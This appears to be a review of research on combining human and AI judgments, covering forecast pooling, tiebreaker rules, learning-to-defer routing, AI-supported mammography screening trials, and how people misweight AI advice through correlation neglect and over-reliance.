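Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) offers a safe way for people to use an AI's estimates when they do not know how accurate the AI is. A scientist can easily compare her predictions for hundreds of experiments with a language model's, but running the experiments to check them is expensive. Byun and Wilder's rule takes the part of the AI's estimate that her own estimate does not predict and moves her estimate a small step in that direction. This step is guaranteed to reduce her expected squared error if the AI's estimates track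 the truth to at least some known minimum degree and if her errors and the AI's have zero or negative correlation.

If the correlation is positive, the guarantee survives only when

shared error < AI's minimum link with the truth × share of noise in the human's estimates

with the first two quantities measured as covariances. For a good forecaster the share of noise is small. If it is 20%, the shared error must be less than a fifth of the AI's minimum link with the truth. So the better the human, the less shared error it takes to remove the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only augmentation, not complementarity.

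### A second person instead of advice

In practice, one easy way to settle disagreements is to ask someone else. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a rule that they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. When all errors are independent, its accuracy is

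p² + 2p(1 − p)q

where p is the accuracy of each human and q is the AI's, 

so the doctor and AI from the earlier table, with a second doctor of the same skill, would get 91.2% right. The second doctor would see only 29% of cases.

The researchers compared this rule with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, fake reviews, news headlines and other material. They simulated the rule by combining the AI's answers with those of people who had worked without AI. The rule was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

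Nearly all of the difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed:

| When they disagreed | AI was right (21% of all cases) | AI was wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Second person chose the right answer | 71% | 47% |
| Person with AI advice ended up right | 34% | 80% |

People given the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. The second person had no answer to defend and sided with the AI far more often. This helped overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rule did about 12 points worse than advice. A hospital that fears the AI's mistakes more than its doctors' might still prefer advice.

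The AI was right in 21 of every 34 disagreements, so the second person had to be right in about 62% of them to match the AI's accuracy. Weighting the two columns gives about 62% for the second person and 52% for people with advice. On average, the tiebreaker rule was roughly as accurate as the AI alone, while people with advice were less accurate. The second person's low score when the AI was wrong also shows that their errors were not independent, because the second person often got the same cases wrong as the AI.

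 The comparison is not quite fair to advice either, because the rule used between 1.2 and 1.5 people per case and advice used one.

Adding explanations to the AI's advice did little to close the gap. The tiebreaker rule beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, was about level in two and lost in three. All three losses were in detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time and a second person was little better than chance. The rule's advantage depended heavily on the tiebreaker's accuracy. When the tiebreaker came from the most accurate third of participants, the rule beat advice by 17 points for the least accurate third and by about 6 points for the most accurate. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, the rule did slightly worse than advice. A clinic could therefore have junior doctors read every case and senior doctors review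 only the disagreements.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also compared the rule with a majority vote of three people, using six datasets. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, including one where the AI was only slightly better than the average person. This fits the paper's calculations, which show that the rule can beat both the AI and the majority vote only when humans and AI are close in skill and their answers are not too similar.

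### Pooling forecasts

Forecasting suits pooling well because forecasters state probabilities that can later be checked against what happened. The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

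Pooling improves AI forecasts even without a human. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that averaging independent runs of one AI system sharply reduced its error, measured by Brier score, between one run and five, with small further gains up to 15. After a further correction to its probabilities, the system matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs but not the mistakes that every run shares. Because extra runs cost little, a human partner should be judged by whether they improve on the averaged AI forecast rather than on a single run.

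Individual people often fail that kind of test. Berger and colleagues found that the AI alone beat the tiebreaker rule in six datasets. Two of these were geopolitical forecasts, one of them with a language model. However, the rule reduced each forecast to a yes or a no, which discarded the confidence that makes pooling most useful.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are much stronger partners. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that the average forecast of several language models had about twice the Brier score of a market. An earlier study by Schoenegger and colleagues found that such an average was about as good as a human crowd, but the people in that crowd forecast without reacting to one another, while traders bet repeatedly and respond to news. A Brier score twice as high means errors about 1.4 times as large, so by the variance condition,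 combining the models' forecast with the market's could improve on the market only if the correlation between their errors were below about 0.7.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave language models saved search results for 150 questions from two prediction markets, collected from September 2026 while the questions were still open. Every model was less accurate than the market. A weaker forecast can still improve a blend if its errors differ enough from the other forecast's, and Halawi and colleagues found in 2024 that a blend of AI and crowd forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Traders can use AI themselves, so a market price is not a purely human forecast.

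Byun and Wilder directly measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5 models. They report a correlation of 0.96 on a large set of forecasting questions, but this figure deserves little weight because the data may contain a fault. The human forecasts have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. Their other test, on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, is more believable and gave a correlation of 0.22.

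The researchers then instructed the AI to reason as a contrarian. On the social science experiments, its average squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but the correlation fell to −0.34. Although the AI's forecasts were less accurate, the error of the combined human and AI forecasts fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049, compared with 0.0052 for the recalibrated human forecasts alone. The improvement was small, and this was the only case in which changing the instructions made the correlation negative.

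Giving the AI different information may work better than telling it to disagree. For the forecasts furthest behind the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the AI had not seen as to information it had misread. Switching search services changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

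## Sending each case to whoever handles it better

Routing needs only one answer per case, so it can save the human work that pooling can't, since pooling needs an answer from both the human and the AI. The AI system first produces a score for the case. A rule then uses the score to estimate how likely the AI is to be right, compares this with how likely the human is to be right on that kind of case, and gives the case to whichever has the better chance.

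Suppose an AI has high confidence on 70% of cases and gets 98% of these right, but only 70% of the rest. A doctor gets 90% of both kinds right.

| | High-confidence cases (70%) | Other cases (30%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 98% | 70% | 89.6% |
| Doctor alone | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Routing | 98% (AI answers) | 90% (doctor answers) | 95.6% |

Routing beats the doctor alone by 5.6 points because the AI is 8 points better on the 70% of cases it handles. It beats the AI alone by 6 points because the doctor is 20 points better on the other 30%. Complementarity requires both advantages. Here, routing also cuts the doctor's caseload by 70%.

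The gain depends on the AI being more accurate when it is more confident. If the AI were right on 89.6% of cases whether or not it was confident, passing 30% of cases to the doctor would give 89.7% accuracy, slightly worse than the doctor alone.

### Learning when to defer

The simplest kind of routing lets the AI decline a case when its confidence falls below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores who gets the case next. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so it hands any possible case to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

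In their alternative, *learning to defer*, the training penalty for handing a case to the human is the human's error on that case, so the penalty is smaller where the human is more accurate. The older method imposes the same penalty for every case the AI hands over. Madras and colleagues prove that the older method is the special case of learning to defer in which the human's expected error is constant.

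Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all mistakes count equally. For a case with features x, the AI should defer if

P(human is right | x) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | x)

If the human's time has a cost, the rule subtracts it from the left side. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions of the rule to several experts, each with their own accuracy and cost.

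The system has to estimate these probabilities from past cases that record both the truth and the human's answer. It needs to predict only whether the human will be right, not what the human will say. This can still be difficult, because the human may have information that the AI lacks, such as what a patient said. The router must recognize the kind of case where such information helps, without having the information itself.

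### Training the AI for the cases it will keep

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the AI and the router separately can waste the AI's abilities. In separate training, developers make the AI as accurate as possible on all cases, build a second model to predict the human's mistakes, and compare the two. Suppose there are two groups of patients, the human is always right on the larger one, and the AI is a simple model that can separate ill from healthy only with a single straight line. If the model is trained on everyone, it fits neither group well. Training it only on the smaller group and sending the larger one to the human would work better. In 200 simulated datasets built along these lines, training the AI and the router together beat training them separately by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

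Their method adds "defer" to the list of answers that the AI can give. For each training example, the AI tries to minimize

loss = −log p(correct answer) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

where p is the probability that the AI assigns to each option. When the human was wrong, only the correct answer reduces the loss. When the human was right, deferring reduces it too. A further setting can shrink the weight on the correct answer in examples that the human got right, so that the AI concentrates on the human's mistakes.

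They tested the method on small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated annotator that copied the answers of real online workers and was right 95.2% of the time. With separate training, the AI kept 79% of the photographs and was right on 96.1% of them, and the whole system scored 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone. With joint training, the AI kept only 52% but was right on 99.2% of them, and the system scored 96.3%.

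These figures also imply that the annotator was right on only about 93% of the photographs that the jointly trained system passed to them. Photographs that were hard for the AI were somewhat harder for people too, so a router that used the annotator's average accuracy would have overestimated their accuracy on these photographs.

Joint training helps most when data are scarce. In a related test with a simulated expert, it beat separate training by 7.8 points when both used 2,000 images, but by only about one point on average when they used the full 50,000. A hospital with a good general-purpose AI may therefore lose little by keeping it as it is and choosing a cut-off for its scores.

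### Confidence that means something

Because the rule compares two probabilities, a mistake in either one can send a case to whoever handles it worse. Suppose the AI in the opening example states 95% confidence on a third of its weak cases, although it is right on only 70% of them. The router leaves these cases with the AI, and overall accuracy drops from 95.6% to 93.6%.

Calibration alone is not enough to route cases well. An AI that is right on 89.6% of cases and states 89.6% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use its confidence to tell cases apart. A poorly calibrated score can be more useful if higher scores reliably go with higher accuracy. Engineers can then use past cases to find the score above which the AI is more accurate than the human. That cut-off works only if new cases resemble the old ones.

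### Breast screening

Breast screening suits routing because fewer than one woman in a hundred has a cancer that screening detects, and many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a router on past examinations from Germany. The AI cleared mammograms that scored below a lower cut-off and flagged those above an upper one, and a radiologist decided the rest. Moving the cut-offs changed the balance between missed cancers and false alarms:

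| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Routing, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Routing, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Routing, fewest missed cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

In its main setting, the router beat the radiologist and the AI on both measures, even though the AI alone was worse than the radiologist. The AI was weak mostly on cases it was uncertain about, which the router gave to the radiologist. But the data contained only cancers that the original two readers had caught between them, so the simulation could not test performance on cancers that both had missed. It also assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining cases exactly as they had without AI. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study.

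The strongest evidence from practice is MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden described in Lång, Josefsson and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first looked at the mammogram without marks, then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

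The AI therefore never gave the final answer. It decided how much human attention each woman's mammogram received. Results from the first 80,000 women show how sharply the scores separated the cases in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 72.3 |

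These counts leave out cancers that the single reader missed among the low scores. To find those, the researchers had to wait for *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 of every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it does not establish a reduction. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a report by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to establish one.

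Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248 versus 109,692).

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. The reported rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of only 11. So most of the extra cancers apparently would not have surfaced before the next screening. The next screening may have caught some of them, when they were harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm,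 and treating them would be overtreatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

Routing probably explains the saved work better than the extra cancers found. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, so using fewer readers should by itself have lowered detection slightly. The AI scores and marks shown to radiologists are a more likely cause of the increase, although the trial did not test them separately. The trial also had no AI-only group, so it cannot show complementarity, but it does show that a human-AI combination can do at least as well as two radiologists with little more than half the reading.

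### A safety net in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and either or both could use Vara's AI software. The software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, a safety-net alert prompted a second look if the radiologist judged the mammogram clear. The radiologist made that judgment before seeing the alert, whereas in Sweden the score was visible from the start.

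After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women were called back for further tests. The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

This evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, so more of the cancers ended up in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable cases, and several checks gave similar results, but randomization would have avoided the problem.

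They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been called back. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms with that tag, and these would have been missed.

However, those radiologists could see the tag, which may have made them less watchful. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate found by those who could see the tag. The difference could be due to chance or to the way radiologists chose cases, but 20 may be too low an estimate of the cancers that full automation would miss. Counting interval cancers would help settle this, but the study had not yet done so.

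Automation would also save less time than the number of cases suggests. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. In the AI group, those tagged as normal made up 59% of the cases but only about 46% of the reading time.

### When the cases change

A cut-off that worked on past patients can fail on new ones. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in 2023 without letting it influence care. They had set its cut-off using data from 2016. The AI would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers changed the cut-offs after about two weeks, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

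The AI ranked mammograms by risk as well on the new data as on the old, with an AUC of 0.98 on both, but the same scores now meant something different. Equipment can have a similar effect. In the older data, the AI called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer.

Google's system was an independent reader, not a router, but a router with a fixed cut-off has the same weakness. Radiologists soon notice if scores drift upwards, because they get too many cases. If scores drift downwards, the system clears more women without a second look, and the missed cancers may take years to appear. Early monitoring is difficult because cancer is rare. The London services found 73 cancers among 9,266 women, and the results varied considerably from week to week.

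Software updates can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This is an improvement, but a clinic that installs the update and keeps its old cut-off is no longer routing cases with the system it tested.

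A router can also widen the gap in error rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of offensive tweets with a human moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The AI alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others, by about 23 percentage points. With a router trained separately from the AI, the gap grew to 45 points, though the moderator's own gap was only 3.

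### What deferral does to the human

Routing also changes the human's job. In the German data, about 6 in every 1,000 women had cancer. If the AI had removed all the mammograms it tagged as normal, the rate among the rest would have been about 14 in 1,000. A radiologist's past accuracy on the full mix may not predict their accuracy on this harder selection. In the opening example, the doctor was right on 90% of the cases that the AI passed on. If that figure fell to 80%, the system would score 92.6%. If it fell below about 71%, the system would do worse than the doctor's original 90%.

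People may also behave differently when they know an AI has declined to answer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of real hospital patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They handled three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the AI withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and instead displayed a message that it was deferring to them.

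The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or among the few right ones that it could withhold:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. Or the predictions that remained on screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder.

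The study used written cases, and the patients without AI always came first, so tiredness could have affected the result. Even so, it casts doubt on simulations such as Leibig and colleagues', which assume that people treat a deferred case like any other. Jabbour and colleagues' router also had information about which predictions were wrong, which no real router has.

How a deferral is worded and displayed can also matter. In an experiment with images, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but could do worse if they also saw its uncertain prediction, especially when that prediction was wrong. The paper warns that this pattern may not hold for other tasks or for people with different expertise.

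Experience with AI may reduce the problem. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, when the AI deferred, the share of needed treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced group was small and contained more physicians, so the difference may reflect their training as well as their familiarity with AI.

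## How people use AI advice, and why it often falls short

Advice, where the AI recommends and the person decides, is the most common way to combine the two. Someone who knew exactly how much to rely on each recommendation could ignore it when it added nothing and follow it when it was better than their own judgment, so on average they would do at least as well as either they or the AI would alone. When people with advice do worse than they would alone, or worse than the AI alone, the loss must come from how they use the advice.

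Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice accordingly:

gain from advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly

The first term is the improvement an ideal user would get from the advice, given what they already know, and it is never negative. Advice does harm when the second term is larger than the first.

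An AI's accuracy is a poor guide to the first term. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of having it is above 40%. The doctor examines a patient and finds a sign that makes the odds of disease 30 times higher, which raises the probability only to about 3%. The AI then reports a pattern in a blood test that the doctor hasn't seen, and this also makes the odds 30 times higher. Neither finding alone would justify treatment, but together they raise the probability to about 47%, so the doctor should treat.

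Now suppose the doctor's suspicion came from the same blood test. The AI's report adds nothing, so the right probability is still 3%. A doctor who mistakes the report for independent evidence will reach 47% and treat a patient who is very probably healthy. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, and *correlation neglect* is the mistake of counting that evidence twice.

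### A model of overlap and trust

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this mistake matters for yes-or-no decisions. Their model treats evidence as a pool of separate clues, some of which the person has, some the AI, and some both. Accuracy then depends on four things:

- *Capability*, written τ, measures how much evidence the person or the AI has. Working alone, either is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(r) is the share of a bell curve that lies below r standard deviations above its middle. A capability of 1 gives 76.0% accuracy, and 0.2 gives 62.4%.
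- Overlap runs from 0, when all the AI's clues are new to the person, to 1, when none are.
- *Awareness* is the share of the overlap that the person takes into account. At 0, correlation neglect is complete.
- *Trust* multiplies the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence. The correct value is 1, and at 0.5 the AI's evidence gets half the weight it should.

The person adds up the two bodies of evidence, using a weight w_H for their own and w_A for the AI's, and picks the answer that the total favours. Their accuracy with advice is Φ(r), where

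r = (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √( 2 (w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A τ_A × overlap) )

The top line is the pull towards the right answer, and the bottom line is noise. The last term is the noise the two partners share, like the shared error when someone averages two house prices. If the person completely neglects this overlap, w_H is 1 and w_A is the person's trust. An ideal user adjusts both weights for it.

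If the person and the AI both have a capability of 1 and the person uses the advice ideally, accuracy is 84.1% at zero overlap, 79.3% at half and 76.0% at full overlap. Accuracy falls because the AI has less to add, not because the person makes a mistake. A person with complete correlation neglect and correct trust would be just as accurate, because they would still weight both judgments equally, which is ideal when the partners are equally capable. Ignoring the overlap would only make them overconfident.

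Neglect lowers accuracy when the partners are unequal. The table applies the formula to a person with a capability of 1, who is right 76.0% of the time alone, has complete correlation neglect and correct trust, and already has 90% of the AI's evidence:

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person with AI | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | person alone |
| 0.2 | 62.4% | 75.2% | person alone |
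| 0.5 | 69.1% | 75.3% | person alone |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | person, with or without AI |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | person with AI |
| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

Kong and colleagues call the range where the unaided person does best *impairment* and the range where the AI alone does best *automation*. Complementarity lies between them, and in this case it covers only capabilities from 0.8 to about 1.07. The complementarity range widens as overlap falls. At an overlap of 0.5 or less, a person with correct trust never suffers impairment, and complementarity lasts at least until the AI's capability is 1.6 times the person's.

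A stronger AI can make the person's decisions worse. From the first row to the second, the AI alone improves by more than three points, while the person with its advice gets slightly worse. The stronger AI supplies more evidence, but the person counts nine-tenths of the added evidence twice. The new evidence starts to outweigh the extra double-counting only when the AI's capability exceeds about 0.29.

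Some distrust can limit the damage. If the person in the second row gives the AI only half the correct weight, accuracy recovers from 75.2% to 75.8%. In general, a person with complete neglect risks impairment only if

overlap > 1 − trust / 2

so halving trust moves the danger point from an overlap of 0.5 to 0.75. But distrust wastes good advice. At an overlap of 0.5, the AI alone overtakes the pair at a capability of 1.62 if trust is correct and at 1.41 if trust is halved. Advising people to trust AI more, or less, therefore makes little sense without knowing how good the AI is and how much of its evidence they already have.

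All the losses in this example are small, and the formula shows that they have to be. If trust is correct, even complete neglect can't reduce r by more than about 6% from its value for the person alone, so someone who is right 76.0% of the time alone would never fall below 74.8%. When advice does serious damage in an experiment, double-counting can explain at most part of it.

### Quiz questions and two chatbots

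Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, the two models in Riedl and Weidmann's study. In the part that Kong and colleagues used, workers first gave an answer and said how confident they were, then saw the AI's response and gave a final answer. The estimates come from 2,199 answers by 315 of the workers.

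In Kong and colleagues' analysis, workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% without AI to 82.4% with it. Workers with GPT-4o scored 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone scored 78.7%, too close to tell apart. Llama looks far better here than in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, probably because Kong and colleagues kept only the cases in which the AI gave a definite answer.

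Workers gave the AI little more than a quarter of the weight they should have (estimated trust was 0.285). When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they ended up following it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the worker's confidence against GPT-4o's accuracy on each question followed it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%. This closed most of the gap with GPT-4o alone, which was still slightly ahead. Double-counting was not the problem, since the estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 0.20, and close to zero in moral reasoning.

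With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was wrong. So reading an AI's argument closely can help, at least when people can spot its mistakes.

ChatBench can't confirm the model's most surprising prediction. At a trust of 0.285, impairment would require an overlap above 0.86, and every overlap in the data is well below that.

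### Radiologists who read the same image

Overlap should be larger when the person and the AI look at the same picture. In the chest X-ray experiment, AI advice brought radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' standard. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the same radiologist's readings of the same patient with and without the AI, mostly made at least two weeks apart.

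On a scale where an ideal user would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's result, radiologists gave their own reading an estimated 0.88 and the AI only 0.26. Underweighting alone can't do harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. The harm came because the radiologists also behaved as if the AI's result were independent of their own reading, which could move them in the wrong direction.

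Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain finding. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance of it, and the AI's output is 30%. Since 30% is three times the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go above 60%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image and is lower than the radiologist's, which may well be a reason to go below 60%. In the data, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists with advice gave higher estimates than radiologists without it, although an ideal user would have given lower ones.

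Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how a person who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI, compared with an ideal user. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the standard, from 0 to 1:

| Response if the person ignored the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no larger than ideal | 25.1% | −0.095 |
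| Right direction, larger than ideal | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The average effect of the AI's advice was close to zero because the gains and losses almost exactly canceled. The advice helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and hurt when the AI was unsure. Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

The researchers chose this account because it fitted the data much better than two alternatives, but they had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The account also describes an average radiologist, and results varied, with 48% of the sample doing better with the AI. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but Martin found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

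### Doctors with language models

A chatbot can discuss a case with a doctor, whereas CheXpert gives only a probability, so the chatbot's advice might be easier to judge. Goh and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomized trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual sources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

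Later trials found larger benefits. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported that, among 92 doctors making decisions about treatment and care, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues used a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Their 70 clinicians scored 75% with the usual sources and 82% to 85% with the system. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over clinicians using the system was not statistically significant.

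Doctors have benefited more from language models since the first trial, but none of the three trials found complementarity. Wang and colleagues' review is consistent with this. The trials used written cases and models that are now well behind the best. A stronger model would score higher on its own, but the first trial shows that doctors' scores may not rise with it.

### When the advice is wrong

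The radiologists and the ChatBench workers gave the AI too little weight. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found people giving it far too much. They deliberately chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and allowed participants to answer "I don't know". Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, gives the main figures:

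| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "I don't know" | 44% | 3% |
| Correct | 27% | 9% |
| Confidence | 30% | 76% |

People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had AI advice, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and answered more accurately. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

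The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how often advice misleads people in ordinary use. On questions that the AI usually gets right, the same readiness to follow it would have raised people's scores. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because other people rely on them as a warning. A manager who hears "I don't know" can ask someone else, but has no reason to check a confident wrong answer.

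Whether people already have an answer of their own may help explain why they underweight AI advice in some experiments and accept it uncritically in others. ChatBench workers had just written an answer down, and radiologists have years of training in reading X-rays. Many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants would otherwise have said that they didn't know, so they had nothing to weigh the advice against. The chest X-ray data also fit this explanation, since advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. But these experiments differ in many other ways, so the explanation is only a guess.

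### Explanations

*Over-reliance* is following the AI when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is ignoring it when it is right. A measure that only increases people's trust in the AI reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance, and one that only decreases trust does the opposite. A remedy reliably improves decisions only if it helps people tell good advice from bad.

Explanations let people check an AI's reasons, but they don't always improve the decisions people make with it. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using an AI about as accurate as the participants. The pairs did better than either partner alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In Kong and colleagues' model, the explanations raised trust without supplying useful evidence.

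The results of the ChatBench workers who outdid the simulated rule suggest that explanations can work better when people can check the reasoning. For example, a reader can verify the steps in a worked answer to a physics problem. A highlighted word in a product review shows what influenced the AI, but does little to help the reader decide whether the AI is right.

### Judging before seeing the advice

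Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this and other designs that force people to think before they accept advice, such as making them wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues found a drawback to judging a case before seeing the AI's advice. Among 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, those who first recorded a provisional judgment agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their own assessment first scored three points lower than those who saw the AI's first, although the difference could be due to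 chance.

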